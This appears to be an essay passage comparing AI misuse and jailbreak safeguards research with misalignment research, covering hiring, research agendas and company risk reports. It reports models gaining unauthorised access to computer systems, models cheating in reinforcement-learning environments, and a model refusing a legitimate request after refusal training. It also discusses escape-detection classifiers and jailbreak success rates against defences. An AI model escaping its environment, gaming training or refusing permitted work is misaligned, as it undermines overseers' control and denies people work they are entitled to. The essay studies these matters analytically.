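By far the largest sum in the table is what F5 paid for one start-up. F5 sells security products to other businesses, which usually worry about leaked customer data and hijacked AI agents rather than pandemics. Cisco similarly bought the start-up Robust Intelligence in 2024, and people from it were on the Cisco team that later jailbroke DeepSeek's R1. Commercial demand can therefore pay for skills that also help prevent the use of AI to develop weapons, even if the customers aren't concerned about weapons.

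Developers' own payrolls can also be large compared with the grants. If Anthropic filled its 32 openings at salaries of $250,000 to $290,000, it would spend $8 million to $9.3 million a year on them. The AI Safety Fund started with a little over $10 million in total.

### Research agendas before and after 2022

Jailbreak research fit within an existing idea of what safety meant. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an influential 2016 agenda by Amodei, then at Google, and several colleagues, described five problems that all concerned accidents, such as a cleaning robot knocking over a vase because nobody told it not to. It mentioned deliberate abuse, but only in a short list of related concerns.

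By 2021 attackers were much more prominent in research agendas. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, which Carlini co-wrote with Dan Hendrycks, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, listed robustness, including robustness to deliberate attack, as the first of its four areas. Steinhardt later worked on the 2023 *Jailbroken* study. The change from 2016 to 2021 can't have been a reaction to ChatGPT, which did not exist yet.

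Newer agendas are more specific about the attacker. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, published in August 2026, is about people or groups outside government who want help with CBRN weapons or cyberattacks. It sets research priorities for five measures: training data filtering, post-training, monitoring, access control and pre-release testing. Access control concerns customers as much as models, and would not have fit well in the 2016 agenda.

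The growth since 2022 therefore seems to have changed how the research is applied more than its basic questions. Researchers already wanted to know how a system behaves when someone tries to make it fail. Governments and companies gave them a particular kind of attacker to focus on and a much stronger reason to work quickly.

### Why researchers might have chosen jailbreaks anyway

A simpler explanation is that researchers who had spent years breaking defences for image classifiers already had the skills to do the same for language models, and needed very little persuading to start. In 2018 Carlini and two colleagues examined nine new defences for image classifiers and broke six of them completely and another partly. In 2025 he and researchers from several AI companies attacked 12 defences for language models. They succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the papers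 introducing those defences had mostly reported success rates near zero.

Attacks are also easier to publish than defences. A new attack only has to work on one model when the researcher tests it, whereas a defence has to withstand attempts to break it by everyone who reads the paper. An attack paper can also report its result as a single number that reviewers understand at once, which may be why so many papers counted any answer without a refusal as a success.

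Misalignment is harder to measure than jailbreaks. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether AI systems would try to escape human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the model to do well on them. With a jailbreak, the researcher can read the answer and check whether it contains the forbidden information. Judging how much that answer would help a criminal is much harder, but researchers can publish without doing it.

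Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rests its argument about misalignment on eight claims. One is that a model is very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects its behaviour everywhere and that Anthropic hasn't noticed. The evidence includes experience with earlier models, attempts to produce misaligned models on purpose, and tests of the current ones. Among the limitations, Anthropic lists that models may recognise tests more often than it thinks. The evidence includes nothing comparable to the 1,736 hours of red-teaming that found one serious breach in Anthropic's classifiers.

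Anthropic worked on misalignment even though it is hard to measure. The misalignment section takes up more than a third of the report's 186 pages. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a blog post that explains the argument, describes the section as more formal than the one on chemical and biological weapons.

Outsiders have also had less information to work with on misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their review for METR as relatively lightweight. They relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication or remove any part, though it removed nothing. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

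Government testers of OpenAI's biological safeguards, by contrast, could study prototypes and attack them again after each fix. Jurkovic and colleagues expected the terms to change, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since promised evaluators more access. For now, though, misuse testers can usually say more precisely what would change their minds.

These explanations fit academics well, who mostly choose their own topics and need to publish. They do much less to explain why a company would monitor for jailbreaks around the clock or hire a nuclear analyst. Neither is likely to lead to a paper, and a company has little reason to pay for them unless it expects people to attempt serious misuse or expects to be held responsible for it.

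### Did misuse work displace misalignment research?

The argument that misuse research draws people away from more valuable work appears in the replies to a 2025 recruitment post by Anthropic's new head of safeguards. *Come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic* (Orr, 2025) invited machine-learning experts to work on classifiers and probes. One commenter replied that most people who could do that job could do something better, such as reducing the risk from misalignment. The commenter thought misuse posed less risk and was closer to being solved. The commenter also argued that safeguards on Anthropic's own service would do nothing about stolen models, other companies' models or open-weight models, and estimated that open-weight models were 6 to 12 months behind the leaders.

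Some researchers changed subject. Sharma and Meg Tong led a 2023 study of why language models tell users what they want to hear, a standard topic in alignment. By early 2025 they were leading the work on constitutional classifiers. Anthropic's safety framework also encouraged work on misuse. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) states that the policy had so far come into force "primarily" over serious human misuse. Misuse research was therefore an obvious choice for researchers who wanted to help release the next model safely.

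Orr's advertisement is also evidence for growth, because it required no safety experience. Hiring an engineer who would otherwise have improved search results doesn't take anyone away from misalignment research. The same is true of hiring most explosives experts and former moderators. Orr replied to the critic that good safeguards at one company put pressure on others, and said that Anthropic's work had influenced his own at Google DeepMind.

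Another commenter thought the main reason to work on safeguards was that the methods and politics might transfer to misalignment. The methods have now transferred in at least one fairly clear case. After its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in the summer of 2026, Anthropic built a classifier that detects a model trying to escape its test environment, blocks the action and alerts a human. The design is very close to that of a classifier that cuts off an answer to a user who wants to poison someone, although it targets misbehaviour by the model instead of the user.

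Researchers have also moved towards work on misalignment. Daniel Ziegler, who led Redwood's 2022 injury project, was one of two internal reviewers of the sabotage report. Andrea Vallone founded OpenAI's model policy research team and led its work on emotionally dependent users, the subject of many of the lawsuits. The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team* describes her later move to Anthropic.

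Misalignment also got more attention while Anthropic was reinforcing its cyber safeguards. In April 2026 the company froze changes to its reinforcement-learning environments for about a month, partly because models were finding ways to cheat in them. It flagged more than a tenth of the environments and restored them only after repairs. Earlier that year, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of whether AI agents inside the companies might operate outside the companies' control.

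Misalignment research suffered its best-known loss in May 2024, when OpenAI dissolved its team working on the alignment of superhuman AI after both the team's leaders left. In July 2023 OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, complained that safety had taken a back seat to products. Companies have a reason to keep working on misuse safeguards because a product launch may depend on them, but alignment research that won't be useful for years lacks that protection.

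Misuse work seems to have enlarged the field much more than it reduced misalignment research, although it probably took a few years of some very good alignment researchers' time. A firmer conclusion would require knowing what the people in these jobs would otherwise have done.

In the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, the institute's Heidy Khlaaf argues that Anthropic has always focused too much on possible catastrophes and too little on harm from current systems, including ordinary chatbot errors. In her view, a researcher who moves from scheming AI to bioweapons is still working on possible catastrophes. Some of the 32 job openings were for analysts of financial scams and cybercrime, which partly addresses her criticism, but a safety framework still gives a company no reason to delay a launch over such harms.

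Misuse safeguards might also make misalignment worse directly. In *Further Meditations on the "Sorry Dave-idad, I'm afraid I can't do that" Incident*, simeon_c (2026) argues that training a model to resist every conceivable attack on a forbidden subject makes it behave erratically whenever a legitimate task comes near that subject. simeon_c blames this for an incident in which an AI system would not do what their co-founder asked. One incident is weak evidence of a general trade-off, and a classifier outside the model could avoid the problem. But if the argument is right, a safeguards team that relies on refusal training could create work for the alignment team.
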